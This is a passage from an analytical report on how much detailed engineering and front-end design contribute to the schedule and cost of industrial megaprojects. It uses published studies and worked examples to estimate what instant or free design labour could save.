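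Holroyd's two schedules give a rough upper limit on how much time ordering equipment early could save after FID. He said that the only difference between the 28-month and 36-month schedules was whether the owner, or the firm managing the project for it, had ordered the key equipment in advance, which makes the saving eight months. He counted from basic design, so some of those eight months would normally fall before FID, and the saving after FID should be smaller.

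This evidence suggests that detailed engineering holds up construction of a megaproject for three to eight months, with about five as the best guess. That is 7% to 18% of Merrow's 44 months. The estimate counts elapsed time rather than designers' working time. In the ammonia example, the bidders take two of the five months before the compressor order.

On some projects there is almost no wait for orders after FID. Holroyd's figures imply that a plant whose equipment takes 32 months to deliver can be ready for startup 28 months after basic design begins only if the buyer orders the equipment at least four months before that design begins. The buyer would have to order a standard machine or reuse an earlier specification, so faster design of the new plant could not bring the order forward.

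More often, an owner orders long-lead equipment (the items that take longest to arrive) during FEED. The work of specifying that equipment then moves from execution into the front end, so any total of possible savings should count it only once.

### A sewage plant with the design first

The City of Winnipeg in Canada planned much less overlap for the upgrade of its South End sewage plant. In the published 66-month plan, the city tenders the work after the engineers finish detailed engineering, and procurement and construction follow the award.

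| Stage | Months | Share of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design | 1–6 | 9% |
| Detailed engineering | 6–14 | 12% |
| Tender, award, procurement and construction | 14–66 | 79% |

Removing both design stages would leave about 52 months, a saving of 21%. Each month of faster design shortens this plan by a month because nothing else is under way during design. On a project with overlapping phases, the same eight months of detailed engineering would run alongside deliveries and site work, so removing them would save less.

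This is a municipal plan, not a record of actual work, and the project is well below the billion-dollar threshold for a megaproject. ReNew Canada's *South End Water Pollution Control Centre* puts its cost at C$335.6 million. Cities often finish the drawings before inviting bids, so that builders can bid on the same work and the public can see that the contract was awarded fairly. An oil company has no such duty to the public and can choose an EPC contractor when the design is only a quarter complete.

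The plant's history also shows how small the design stages were compared with its other delays. An earlier plan, in Stantec's *SEWPCC Upgrading/Expansion Conceptual Design Report* (2009), allowed one year for detailed design, tendering and award, followed by two and a half to three years of construction. The city needed the upgraded plant in operation by mid-2012 because stricter limits in its licence would take effect at the end of that year. ReNew Canada gives the completion date as 2021.

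That is about nine years late, whereas the 66-month plan allows 14 months for all the design. Stantec had spent most of 2008 on the conceptual design, and the city took until late February 2009 to comment on the draft. The city was still reviewing how to contract for the work at that point. Instant design would have shortened Stantec's part, but not the time the city spent on its comments and its contracting review.

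The later plan also allows more time for procurement and construction. If tender and award take four months in both plans, that time grew from 30–36 months to 48. The increase of 12 to 18 months is about as long as the preliminary design and detailed engineering together.

Winnipeg has since looked into speeding up the upgrade of its larger North End plant, to finish in 2030 instead of 2032. Shanks (2024), the director of the city's water and waste department, names resources, the limits of the site and the need to keep the plant operating as constraints. The lack of resources might include a shortage of engineers, but faster design would not create more room on the site or allow the plant to shut down during the work.

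Design and construction also overlap more on the North End project, because the city divided it into packages. In early 2024 crews were building the headworks, where sewage enters the plant, while engineers were still working on the preliminary design of the nutrient removal facilities. A 66-month plan that completes each design stage before starting the next is therefore not typical even of all municipal work.

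### Late drawings in the Korean studies

The estimate so far assumes that designers stay ahead of the crews once construction begins. When they don't, design can hold up the site again. A crew can have finished steel and delivered pipe but be unable to work because the designers haven't issued the drawings for that part of the plant. Contractors call the areas where a crew has everything it needs "work fronts", and they lose time when these run out.

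Yi and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation to test how much such delays matter on three onshore oil and gas projects. The software ran each schedule 1,000 times, choosing a random length for every activity between an optimistic and a pessimistic value. The researchers noted the date by which 85% of the runs had finished, then delayed selected engineering, procurement and construction activities by 2, 10, 30 or 60 days and measured how far that date moved.

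Engineering delays had up to ten times as much effect on completion as delays in procurement or construction. Within engineering, piping design had the greatest effect. In project 1, the critical activities included the basis of the process design, the drawings of the pipe layout, and piping and painting work on site.

The factor of ten must come largely from differences in float, the time an activity can slip without delaying completion, because in an ordinary schedule a 30-day delay to one activity in any phase can delay completion by at most 30 days. Suppose that a piping drawing has no float and a pump delivery has 27 days. A 30-day delay to the drawing delays completion by 30 days, and the same delay to the pump delays it by three. The drawing has ten times the effect only because the pump delivery has float.

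The researchers also chose three projects with very little float, on which almost any delay would affect completion. They tested activities on the critical path or within 30 days of it, so the results don't apply to the thousands of drawings with more time to spare. (Home-office tasks, mostly engineering and purchasing, made up 41% of the 4,400 activities in project 1, but that is a count of activities and not a share of the time.)

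Speeding up design may save less time than an equal delay would add. Piping drawings that are 60 days late may delay the plant by 60 days, but finishing them 60 days early would save only 20 days if another chain of work has 20 days of float. Faster design would save more only if that chain also contained design work.

Project 2's critical activities included making the main compressor package, building and shipping the first module (a section of the plant assembled elsewhere), and commissioning. The contractor could finish every drawing early and still have to wait for the compressor and the module. Yi and colleagues' study is good evidence that late piping design can delay a tight project, but it doesn't show that instant piping design would save ten times as much as faster construction.

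### How complete the drawings must be

Contractors can also avoid waiting for drawings by building from unfinished ones. Kim, Lee and Choi studied the results on offshore platforms and floating plants in *Detail Engineering Completion Rating Index System (DECRIS)* (2018). Three South Korean shipbuilders had carried out more than half of the world's offshore oil and gas EPC megaprojects, mostly for a fixed price. Penalties for late delivery could reach $1 million to $2 million a day, so a 60-day delay could cost up to $120 million.

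The penalties gave the yards a strong reason to start cutting steel early. When the final design differed, they had to reorder equipment and rebuild what they had already made. Kim and colleagues list this among eight likely reasons for the shipbuilders' losses of more than $10 billion between 2013 and 2015. The others include inexperience with fast-track projects and failure to check the owner's FEED properly.

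The researchers developed a score for how complete detailed engineering is when a yard is about to cut steel. Industry experts chose the items and weighted them. Across 13 completed megaprojects, differences in the score accounted for 71% of the differences in cost and schedule performance (R-squared = 0.71). CII's Project Definition Rating Index, which owners use to judge whether a project is ready for full funding, accounted for only 4%.

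The 71% is probably too high. With 13 projects, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for such a result runs from about 30% to 90%. The researchers also scored the projects after completion, when the scorers may well have known which ones had gone badly. They also predicted the performance of one project that was still under way and report a good match, but a single project is a weak test.

CII's index may have done badly because owners use it at the end of FEED, before the yard starts detailed engineering. A yard can receive a good FEED package and still start cutting steel too soon.

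The two Korean studies suggest different uses for faster design. If design were instant, a yard could start cutting steel earlier with drawings as complete as today's, which might bring forward the delivery date. It could also start on the same date with better drawings, which would reduce rebuilding. Kim and colleagues look for the earliest point at which the design is complete enough to start building, because waiting for every drawing also delays the project.

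### Engineering that finishes late

Late engineering is common outside Korea too. Mishra reported in 2025 that engineering on onshore industrial projects takes about 50% longer than planned on average. If the company scheme's 9–12 months is a typical planned duration, the work would take about 14 to 18 months in practice.

If every stage of engineering slipped equally, the first construction drawings would arrive 4.5 to 9 months after FID instead of the estimated 3 to 6. The upper end would be slightly beyond the three-to-eight-month range. But Mishra doesn't say where the slip occurs, and it could be concentrated in the later drawings, which depend on more manufacturers and more prior decisions.

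Routine onshore projects finish 3 to 6 months late on average, according to Mishra. If engineering was due to take 12 months and took 18, between half and all of its six-month delay would be enough to explain the late completion. If it was due to take 18 months and took 27, between a third and two thirds of its nine-month delay would be enough. These shares are rough upper limits, since late equipment and slow construction also delay projects, and the averages for late completion and engineering overrun may not come from the same set of projects.

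Mishra also warns about drawings that come out in the wrong order. A contractor might have issued 70% of its drawings, as planned, but not the ones for the pipe rack the crew wants to build next. A progress report based on the percentage of drawings completed would show no problem, but the crew would have to stop, move elsewhere or build around the missing pipe rack.

In IPA's survey, owners most often blamed engineering delays on contractors' lack of available staff and on inexperience. Instant design labour would remove the staff shortage almost by definition. It might also remove the problem of inexperience if the work were correct, though Mishra wants owners to assign more engineers to monitoring progress and checking quality. These were owners' views of their contractors, who might have put more of the blame on owners' late decisions.

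Faster design could therefore save more than the first three to eight months on a project whose drawings are late because its contractor is short of engineers. If engineering finishes six months late and delays the plant by four, for example, designers who kept to the original dates would save those four months, and even faster designers could also shorten the wait at the start. On a project whose drawings are already on time, faster design could shorten only that initial wait.

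### Longer waits for equipment

Engineering has been slipping, and manufacturers have also become slower. Mishra says equipment that took 18 months to arrive before the pandemic now takes 24. He calls this figure anecdotal, but IPA also found that project teams identified procurement as their major risk on more than 75% of the projects above $50 million that it examined in 2024, a share that had risen steadily since 2020. Mishra says suppliers are stretched and aren't investing in more capacity, and he doesn't expect the shorter delivery times to return.

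Six extra months would move the ammonia plant's compressor from month 21 to month 27, and its first run from month 25 to month 31. Designers who worked instantly would still save three months, but that would be 10% of the total instead of 12%. The foundation would have 11 months of float instead of five, so faster foundation drawings would matter even less.

To receive the compressor on the old date, the owner would have to order it six months earlier, which is one month before FID. Bidders need two months to prepare their offers, so the FEED engineers would have to finish the specification three months before FID. Faster design could help them do so, but the owner would also have to risk the money for the compressor before deciding whether to build the plant.

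## Measuring the share of cost that goes to design

Design accounts for roughly 8–15% of the cost of a very large plant. The owner spends about 3–5% before the final investment decision (FID), and detailed engineering costs perhaps another 5–10%. Most of the remaining cost, roughly 85–92% of the total, goes to equipment, materials and construction crews.

### Front-end shares from 1% to 9%

Merrow puts the front end of a megaproject at 3–5% of its eventual cost. Two projects come close to that range. The company that cancelled its $7 billion plant in the Middle East had already spent more than $250 million, or at least 3.6% of the planned total. For Alaska LNG, the state estimated $2.4 billion for pre-FEED and FEED, which is 3.7% to 5.3% of the $45 billion to $65 billion White gave for the whole project.

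Van der Weijde's Delft University of Technology thesis, *Front-End Loading in the Oil and Gas Industry* (2008), gives a wider range of 1–7% of capital expenditure. This covers everything up to FID, including the early business studies. The figure comes from De Groen and colleagues (2003), whose work van der Weijde links to NAP, a Dutch network of process-industry companies.

Marton gives a higher figure for projects at existing plants, such as replacing old equipment or complying with a new regulation. The projects that IPA rated Good or Best spent 8–9% of total installed cost on definition. Only 13% of projects in the past five years earned those ratings, while 58% were rated Poor or Inadequate. Marton associates spending three percentage points more on the front end with savings of about 15% overall, which implies that the badly defined projects spent 5–6%, at least as large a share as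 a typical megaproject.

The main reason is probably size. A safety review needs the same specialists whether a pump moves ten tonnes an hour or a thousand, and a larger pump doesn't need many more drawings. At an existing plant, engineers also have to measure old pipes and check the old drawings for errors.

eCampusOntario's *Cost Estimation* reproduces figures from Exxon's engineering arm that show a similar effect among very large plants. The figures cover three types of energy project under study during the 1970s energy crisis. The last column shows detailed engineering hours divided by cost.

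| Plant | Cost ($ billion) | Hours of basic design | Hours of detailed engineering | Detailed hours per $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shale | 2.5 | 80,000 | 3–4 million | 1,200–1,600 |
| Coal gasification | 4 | 200,000 | 4–5 million | 1,000–1,250 |
| Oil sands | 8–10 | 100,000 | 6–8 million | 600–1,000 |

At the midpoints, the oil sands plant needs just over half as many hours per million dollars as the oil shale plant. Three plants that use different processes are weak evidence of a general rule, and a modern plant would cost far more in today's dollars. But the pattern fits the gap between Merrow's megaprojects and Marton's site projects.

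### Which costs count

The front end's share of cost depends on which total the analyst divides by. Suppose an owner spends $200 million on the front end, before FID, for a plant with a budget of $5 billion, of which $4 billion goes to the EPC contractor. The front end is 4% of the budget but 5% of the EPC price. If the plant ends up costing $6.25 billion, the front end is 3.2% of the final cost.

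Merrow defines a megaproject by its total capital cost, so his 3–5% is presumably a share of everything the owner spends on the plant. Pavone and Arné (2017), in *Estimation of Project Cost Beyond EPC Construction Costs*, instead express front-end costs as percentages of the EPC estimate. Their employer's standard EPC estimates leave out land and assume construction is instantaneous, so they also leave out interest. The same front-end cost is therefore a higher percentage of such an estimate than of the whole project's cost.

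Analysts also disagree about what belongs in the front end. Pavone and Arné's list of costs before the EPC contract includes pre-FEED and FEED, but also studies of competitors and raw material suppliers, choosing a process licence, soil surveys, environmental studies and permit applications. Designers do only some of this work, so a front-end figure might cover just the engineering contractor's invoices or also include years of work by the owner's lawyers and environmental consultants.

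The US National Energy Technology Laboratory's rules for estimating the cost of power plants (NETL, 2021) include FEED in a broad category, "other owner's costs", which they set at 15% of the plant's cost before owner's costs. The 15% also covers legal fees, permits, roads outside the site, the owner's own engineers and a reserve for problems such as a delayed startup, so it doesn't show how much FEED alone costs. Using it as the cost of the front end would give at least three times Merrow's figure. NETL took the 15% from a single communication with the engineering contractor Black & Veatch, so it is a rule of thumb even for the whole category.

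Owners and contractors can also report different shares. *Investigating the Effect of Front-End Planning in Fast-Track Delivery Systems* (Radhakrishnan Nair Sindhu, 2016) cites a 2012 study by Bosfield that used CII data. On small projects, contractors reported spending a larger share on the front end than owners did, but on larger infrastructure projects, owners reported the larger share.

### Detailed engineering and the 10% attributed to CII

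Software vendors' marketing often cites the Construction Industry Institute (CII) for the claim that engineering makes up about 10% of a plant's cost. A search found no CII publication that gives 10% as an overall average. The closest match is CII's *A Framework and Practices for Cost-Effective Engineering* (1998), which puts engineering at 5–10% of total installed cost for projects that consist mainly of standard equipment, and 15–20% for custom-designed process plants. Vendors may have taken 10% from the top of the lower range, or picked a round number between the two ranges.

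The researchers asked whether owners could cut engineering to 2% of total installed cost. They concluded that owners could do so on projects with standard equipment but not on custom process plants, where only some reduction might be possible. Cutting engineering from 5–10% to 2% saves 3–8% of total installed cost. Owners who buy standard equipment can therefore already avoid most of the design cost without AI, by reusing existing designs.

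The ranges are almost 30 years old, and it is unclear whether they include FEED. Poddar's *Systematic Engineering Drives EPC Project Success* gives similar figures of 10–20% for engineering, 35–45% for procurement and 40–50% for construction. Poddar is an experienced consultant but shows no project data, so these figures are expert opinion.

NETL's rules allow a rough check for power plants. They set the contractor's services at 15–20% of the "bare erected cost", which is the cost of the equipment, the buildings and the labour to install them. Engineering's share of the total cost is lower than this, because the services also include purchasing and managing the construction site, and the bare erected cost leaves out a large part of the total.

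If the bare erected cost is $3 billion, the services cost $450 million to $600 million. NETL then adds 15–30% for contingencies (costs that estimators expect but can't yet specify) and at least 20% for the owner's costs. The total is $4.8 billion to $5.6 billion, and the services make up 8–12% of it. If we assume that designers account for two thirds of the cost of services, detailed engineering makes up about 5–8% of the plant's total cost.

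NETL's figures are lower than CII's range for custom plants and closer to its range for standard equipment, as expected, because NETL assumes a reasonably standard plant with no unusual equipment. An ammonia plant or an LNG terminal that uses a proven process probably falls between the two types, and a first-of-a-kind plant should cost more to design than either.

### Do the two sets of shares agree?

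Poddar also estimates that the front end takes 15–25% of a project's engineering effort, so the front-end shares can be compared with the engineering shares. If engineering is 20% of a plant's cost and a quarter of that work happens in the front end, front-end engineering is 5% of the plant's cost. The table shows the same calculation for each range, assuming that the published engineering shares include the front end.

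| Source of the engineering share | Engineering | Front-end engineering |
|---|---|---|
| CII, standard equipment | 5–10% | 0.8–2.5% |
| Poddar | 10–20% | 1.5–5% |
| CII, custom process plants | 15–20% | 2.3–5% |

Most of these results are at or below Merrow's 3–5%, as expected, because Merrow's figure also includes front-end costs such as soil borings and licences. In the invented ammonia plant, engineering made up two thirds of the cost of FEL 2 and FEL 3, and two thirds of 3–5% is 2–3.3%, which is consistent with the results in the table. The agreement is reassuring but not strong evidence, because ranges this wide would overlap even if some were wrong by a third.

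Marton's 8–9% doesn't fit. If two thirds of it were engineering, and a quarter of all engineering were done before FID, engineering would take 21–24% of the project's cost. If only 15% were done before FID, Poddar's lower figure, engineering would take 36–40%, which is hard to believe. Probably either small projects at existing plants have a larger share of their engineering done before FID, or IPA's definition costs include more work by the owner's staff.

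Exxon's figures from the 1970s seem to contradict Poddar in the other direction, because basic design is only 1–5% of the engineering hours. At Poddar's 15–25%, the front end of the coal gasification plant would have taken 700,000 to 1.7 million hours instead of 200,000. The most likely explanation is that Exxon counted only the process design, such as the flow diagrams and the main equipment sizes. In that case, contractors would have drawn the P&IDs and the layouts during detailed engineering, whereas owners now pay for much of that work before FID.

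Poddar's range is also slightly lower than the 20–30% of engineering that Batavia considers necessary for a full-funding estimate. The example below uses 25% because it is within both ranges.

### A $5 billion plant

Suppose an owner builds a plant for $5 billion using a proven process. The front end costs 4% of the total, the middle of Merrow's range, and detailed engineering costs 8%. FEL 3 contains about five times as much engineering as FEL 2, as in the company scheme in *Alignment of Work Phase Terminology*. The other costs are invented, and all figures except those in the last column are in millions of dollars.

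| Stage | Engineering | Surveys, licences, permits and owner's staff | Total | Share of plant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEL 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.2% |
| FEL 2 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 1.0% |
| FEL 3 | 110 | 30 | 140 | 2.8% |
| Detailed engineering | 400 | | 400 | 8.0% |
| All design stages | 535 | 65 | 600 | 12.0% |

Free design labour would save at most $535 million, or 10.7% of the plant's cost. The real saving would be smaller because the engineering bill also covers software, offices, management and the contractor's profit, and someone would still have to check the work. The owner would also have to negotiate a lower price, or the contractor would keep the difference.

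The value of opening a year earlier is harder to calculate and easy to exaggerate. Suppose the plant sells $1.5 billion of product a year and spends half of that on raw materials, staff and repairs. Opening a year earlier brings in $750 million of operating income, not $1.5 billion. If the plant runs for 30 years either way, it also closes a year earlier, so the owner gives up the last year's income.

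Income that arrives sooner is worth more because the owner can use it to repay lenders and investors. NETL uses a cost of capital of 5.14% a year after inflation for a large, financially stable utility. At that rate, the $750 million that the owner gives up 30 years later is worth $167 million at the planned startup date, so the early start is worth $583 million on that date. If startup is five years after FID, the early start is worth $454 million at FID, when the owner is also paying for design.

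However, the owner must also pay for the plant sooner. NETL spreads the cost of a coal plant over five years, with 10% in the first year and then 30%, 25%, 20% and 15%. If the project saves a year before FID, all $4.8 billion of spending after the front end happens a year earlier, which costs the owner $224 million. If it saves a year after FID instead, by fitting five years of spending into four, the extra cost is $85 million.

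The next table compares these results with those at a higher rate of 10%, since an oil or chemical company would probably expect a better return than a utility. All figures are in millions of dollars, valued at FID and before tax.

| | At 5.14% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Income a year earlier | 454 | 439 |
| Net value if the year comes out of the front end | 230 | 40 |
| Net value if the year comes out of execution | 369 | 294 |
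| Design labour saved, at most | 535 | 535 |

On these assumptions, free design labour is worth more than receiving income a year earlier, though not much more if the year is saved during execution. If the owner still had to pay a third of the engineering bill for checking, management and software, the saving would be about $357 million, almost the same as the $369 million from opening a year earlier at the lower rate.

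The result depends mainly on how profitable the plant is. At 5.14%, a year saved in execution is worth more than the whole engineering bill if the plant earns more than about $1 billion a year. For a year saved in the front end, the threshold is about $1.25 billion. A plant that earned only $370 million a year would just cover its cost of capital, so moving the whole project a year earlier would be worth nothing. An owner should therefore care more about the completion date than the engineering bill if the plant is very profitable, but not if it is marginal.

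The example also leaves out reasons to hurry that don't appear in an average year's income, such as a sales contract with a deadline or a temporary shortage of the product. If design labour were free, the owner would save the engineering cost whether or not the plant opened sooner, and could also gain from an earlier opening. Opening a month sooner is worth roughly a twelfth as much as opening a year sooner.

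### Cheap months

In the same example, FEL 2 and FEL 3 cost $190 million. If they last 22 months, the owner spends about $9 million a month. If execution lasts 44 months, the owner spends about $109 million a month, more than 12 times as much. The front end can therefore take a third of the time but only 4% of the money. Even so, planners often blame their failures on a lack of time or the high cost of front-end planning, Merrow says in ENR's *Project Failures Often Pre-Ordained by Shortchanging Scoping Phases*.

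The cost of design can be used to estimate how many hours the designers worked, but not how long the owner waited for them. At $110 an hour, the engineering in FEL 2 and FEL 3 comes to about 1.2 million hours. About 340 people could do that work in 22 months, or 680 people in 11 months if the larger team worked just as efficiently. The cost share would be the same in both cases. The engineering cost would also hardly change if about 470 people finished in 16 months and the owner then waited six months for a permit.

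In a thesis on 439 industrial projects from CII's database, Radhakrishnan Nair Sindhu measured front-end effort by cost alone, reasoning that duration may not show how much effort went in.

Owners don't save much by cutting the cost of design labour, because it is a small share of a project's cost. If the owner of the $5 billion plant moved half of the engineering hours to an office that charged half as much, they would save $134 million, or 2.7% of the plant's cost. That is less than the error in even a good estimate at FID, since the actual cost can easily be 10% higher or lower. If the cheaper team delayed startup by a little over four months, the lost income alone would cancel the saving, and the owner might also have to pay idle construction crews.

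Moran's *Competitive Pricing of Process Plants* gives a rate of £150 ($230) an hour for an experienced process design engineer in the UK. At that rate, the same 4.9 million hours of engineering would cost $1.1 billion instead of $535 million. Few owners would pay that rate on average, because real teams also include drafters and junior engineers, but a plant with a new process would need more hours from specialists, which would raise the average.

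## Separating design work from waiting

Even if designers worked instantly, the front end of a megaproject would probably still take at least half as long as it does now. Only part of the time between the start of FEL 2 and the final investment decision (FID) depends on how fast engineers calculate and draw. The project also waits for board meetings, soil tests and manufacturers' replies.

### Four kinds of elapsed time

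Time in a design phase goes to design work and to waiting for decisions, physical facts and answers from outside parties. The examples here come from the invented ammonia plant.

Design work means calculation, drawing and checking by engineers who work for the owner or its engineering contractor. Suppose they take eight weeks to draw and check the piping and instrumentation diagrams (P&IDs) for one section of the plant. Free design labour would cut those eight weeks to almost nothing, whether it speeds up only the project's own designers (the narrow reading) or also the office work of vendors, bidders and reviewers (the broad reading).

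The owner and its partners make the decisions. Suppose the owner takes ten weeks to choose between two sites. Engineers spend three weeks comparing the sites, the finance department spends three weeks reviewing the comparison, and the directors take four weeks to meet and agree. The narrow reading removes the engineers' three weeks, and the broad reading also removes the finance review. Both leave the directors' four weeks in place.

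Physical facts come from drilling, sampling and measuring. For the soil investigation, engineers spend a week choosing where to drill, a crew and a laboratory spend nine weeks drilling and testing, and the testing firm spends two weeks writing its report. The narrow reading removes only the first week, while the broad one also removes the two weeks of report writing. Neither reading shortens the year it takes to collect wave and weather records, the 26 weeks a pilot plant has to run to show how fast a catalyst wears out, or the drilling that brings up ore samples for a mine.

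Outside answers come from vendors, bidders, lenders, authorities and licensors (companies that own a process and sell the right to use it). Suppose engineers write an enquiry for the main compressor in one week, and the manufacturer's engineers take seven weeks to reply with a price and preliminary dimensions. The saving is one week under the narrow reading and eight under the broad one. For an air permit, engineers might take four weeks to write the application and the authority 20 weeks to review it. The law might then require six weeks of public comment.

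| Task | Main kind of time | Weeks today | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw and check P&IDs | Design work | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose a site | Decisions | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Investigate the soil | Physical facts | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Get the compressor offer | Outside answers | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Get the air permit | Outside answers | 30 | 26 | 6 |

Some outside answers would stay slow even under the broad reading, because the two sides disagree. Two companies can argue for weeks about who pays for a late delivery after their lawyers have finished drafting. Mishra reports that contractors have become very wary of risk, so owners now face fewer bidders, strong resistance to their contract terms and long negotiations.

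### Basic data, shaping and project definition

Merrow describes the front end of a megaproject as three streams of work (basic data, shaping and project definition) that run in parallel until the owner authorizes the project.

Basic data are the facts and choices that govern the design. Engineers rely on them to determine which materials to use, how much heat and material pass through each step and therefore how large the equipment must be, where to set the controls, and what hazards to guard against. Basic data also include the plant's location and the limits builders find when they review the plans, such as the heaviest load a local road can carry.

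Shaping means dividing the project's value among the stakeholders so that each is satisfied enough not to disrupt the project. Merrow defines stakeholders as people who want something from the project and can either get it or cause serious trouble for the owner. At the ammonia plant, the price of natural gas determines how much of the profit goes to the gas supplier, and the tax terms determine how much goes to the government. The lead owner's business staff should negotiate these terms, with support from engineers.

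The project definition stream covers the scope, the engineering and the execution plan. Designers do most of their work here, so free design labour would mainly speed up one of the three streams. But the streams depend on each other. Engineers can't size equipment without basic data, and stakeholders can't divide the value of a plant until they know roughly what it costs.

Design work done before the basic data are final is often wasted. Suppose engineers need 20 weeks to design the section that cleans the natural gas, and a laboratory needs 16 weeks to collect and analyse enough samples to determine the gas's sulphur content. If the engineers wait for the results, they finish in week 36. If they start at once with an assumed sulphur content and the assumption is right, they finish in week 20. If it's wrong and they have to redo half of the first 16 weeks' work, they need eight weeks for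 the corrections and four for the remaining design, and finish in week 28.

| What the engineers do | Finished today (week) | Finished with instant designers (week) | Labour-bound share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the results | 36 | 16 | 56% |
| Start at once, wrong assumption | 28 | 16 | 43% |
| Start at once, right assumption | 20 | 16 | 20% |

If designers worked instantly, the design would be ready in week 16 in all three cases, because nobody can confirm it before the laboratory results arrive. Eliminating the same 20 weeks of drawing therefore cuts the elapsed time by between a fifth and more than half. The saving is largest for teams that wait for their data before they draw, and smallest for teams that already draw while they wait and guess the results well.

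Merrow says that most of the basic data should ideally be ready before FEL 2 starts. Later changes affect more of the design. If the sulphur result arrives during FEL 3, the engineers may have to add a vessel to the P&IDs, move nearby equipment on the plot plan, write another specification and revise the estimate. When basic data are incomplete, he says, the scope usually omits essential items, so early estimates are too optimistic and costs grow during FEED.

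A change in the basic data can also undo the shaping. Suppose the partners have agreed on a gas price that gives each of them an acceptable return, and the extra gas treatment then adds $100 million to the cost of the plant. Even if designers could revise the drawings the same day, the partners might spend months renegotiating the price.

Nuclear power is Merrow's main example of basic data that never settled. The data kept changing while companies built the first 80 or so reactors in the United States and Europe, and each new design brought so many more changes that it became another first of its kind. He also says that public opposition has slowed the front end of nuclear projects but has not often disrupted construction. Faster design work would do little to shorten the delays that opposition causes.

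*Project Cycle Time Reduction*, a chapter in the National Research Council's early-2000s review of US Department of Energy projects, describes a similar mistake. Some project teams felt they had no time to develop a technology at small scale, so they did the research on the full-scale project. The reviewers concluded that these projects took longer and cost much more than if the teams had done the research first.

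In Merrow's data, 34% of all megaprojects succeeded, compared with 83% of those whose owners had completed all three streams. Owners who complete all three are probably better at running projects in other ways too, so the difference overstates the effect of the front-end work. It is still a reason for owners to do more than finish the drawings.

### Days and hours in 33 planning activities

George (2007), in *Information Flow to Support Front End Planning*, collected data on both the effort and the elapsed time of front-end work. George and a CII research team divided front-end planning into 33 activities, from defining the business objectives to obtaining licences, and mapped the documents and data that pass between them. Respondents for 51 projects then estimated how many days each activity had taken and how many hours the owner's staff and outsiders had spent on it.

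The projects were much smaller than megaprojects. The 50 with a known cost totaled a little over $2.9 billion, an average of about $58 million, and none cost more than $1 billion. Nearly three quarters were industrial or manufacturing projects, and about half were renovations or maintenance.

The median project had about 6.4 hours of work per activity-day, calculated by dividing its total hours by its total activity-days, and 31 of the 50 projects that reported durations had fewer than eight. Assuming respondents counted working days, a typical activity therefore occupied less than one full-time person.

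The low figure could come from waiting or from people dividing their time between activities. Suppose an engineer works for a week on a specification and then waits four weeks for a manufacturer's comments. The activity takes 40 hours over 25 working days, or 1.6 hours a day. Another engineer has five activities that need 40 hours each and works on all of them every day for five weeks. Each of those activities also averages 1.6 hours a day. If both engineers could do their work instantly, the first project would save one week and the second would save all five.

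Some individual projects do look like a mixture of steady design and long waits. The respondent for one of them gave these figures:

| Activity | Days | Hours | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory issues | 180 | 80 | 0.4 |
| Selecting the EPC contractor | 365 | 400 | 1.1 |
| Scope of utilities and off-site facilities | 180 | 1,280 | 7.1 |
| Design criteria, PFDs and P&IDs | 120 | 1,200 | 10.0 |
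| Preliminary cost estimates | 120 | 1,200 | 10.0 |

The regulatory work took 80 hours, which one person could do in two weeks, but it lasted for months. Another project showed the reverse, with 10.7 hours of work a day on regulatory issues and 2.1 on design criteria and P&IDs. Across all the projects, the medians for the two activities are almost the same, at about eight and seven hours a day. The ratio of hours to days therefore doesn't reliably separate waiting from design.

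The data are also rough, because respondents estimated the figures from memory. Some seem to have multiplied the days by eight to get the hours, which makes the ratio meaningless for those projects. The largest project, with about 716,000 hours, supposedly spent 3,600 days refining its public relations plan. Activities also overlap, so their days add up to more than the length of the front end.

George's averages are more useful for showing who has work to do. On projects where respondents considered front-end planning effective, nine activities that mainly involve engineers and estimators, such as the P&IDs, the site plan and the cost estimate, took about 37% of the activity-days. Business planning, from market research to the funding plan, took about the same share. The selection of the nine activities is a judgement. Their share would be higher for FEL 2 and FEL 3 alone, because George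 also includes the early business case.

The survey also covered whether everything engineers needed for the design criteria and P&IDs was readily available. On 16 of 40 projects, respondents disagreed that it was or were neutral. These answers were more common on projects that fell short of their business aims (8 of 12) than on those that achieved them (8 of 28). The survey did not measure how long anyone waited for missing information.

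Such gaps can arise when design work has to wait for inputs. In George's scheme, engineers need eight inputs to complete the design criteria, including the final project objectives, the environmental scope and the risk plan. The final project objectives also feed into 15 of the 33 planning activities. If the owner takes an extra month to settle the objectives, those 15 activities have to wait or proceed on assumptions.

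George concluded that successful projects often spent more time and effort on front-end planning, which would be a reason not to cut it short, but the evidence is weak. George compared successful and less successful projects on the days, owner's hours and outsiders' hours spent on each activity, using four definitions of success. That makes 384 comparisons for the 32 activities with data, of which about 19 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. The tables list 28 that passed, 23 of them with higher values for the successful projects. George also converted every figure to a percentage of its project's total before comparing them, so the results can show that successful projects divided their time differently, but not that they spent more of it.

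### Where labour is the constraint

The best evidence that design labour delays the front end comes from owners' staffing problems. According to Mishra, the most common complaint about project organizations is that the documents they prepare for gate reviews are late and poor. He traces this to a shortage of people, skills and experience. In a 2024 study of 25 industrial companies, two thirds considered themselves understaffed. Many have senior engineers and new recruits but few people in between to train the recruits. Retirements were already causing the problem before the pandemic, which made it worse.

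His account gives a rough lower limit for the share of front-end time that depends on labour. If staff shortages caused all of the 15% increase in front-end time since the pandemic, ending them would cut today's front end by 13% (0.15 ÷ 1.15). Instant design would save more, because even a fully staffed team takes time to design a plant.

The 13% is too high if something else caused part of the lengthening, such as slower partners or harder negotiations. The survey can't rule this out, since it covers 25 companies and relies on their own opinion of their staffing, and heads of engineering departments rarely report being overstaffed.

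Some of the people that projects are short of aren't designers. Merrow estimates that an industrial project comparable to a nuclear power plant needs about 200 of the owner's own staff during late development and execution, including estimators, schedulers, construction managers and future operators as well as engineers. An owner could have all the drawings it needs and still lack people with other skills, such as checking that a crane can reach a vessel.

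The National Research Council found similar problems in the early 2000s. It recommended that the Department of Energy save time at the front end by organizing and staffing projects sooner, and warned against spending less time on conceptual engineering. Many projects started slowly because managers didn't release people from other assignments, and the reviewers said teams hardly ever started too early.

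Instant design would shorten only some of these slow starts. It would remove a 12-week wait for process engineers who are still designing another plant, because that design would already be finished. It wouldn't shorten a wait for a project manager to become available, even if that wait also lasted 12 weeks.

### Waiting for approval

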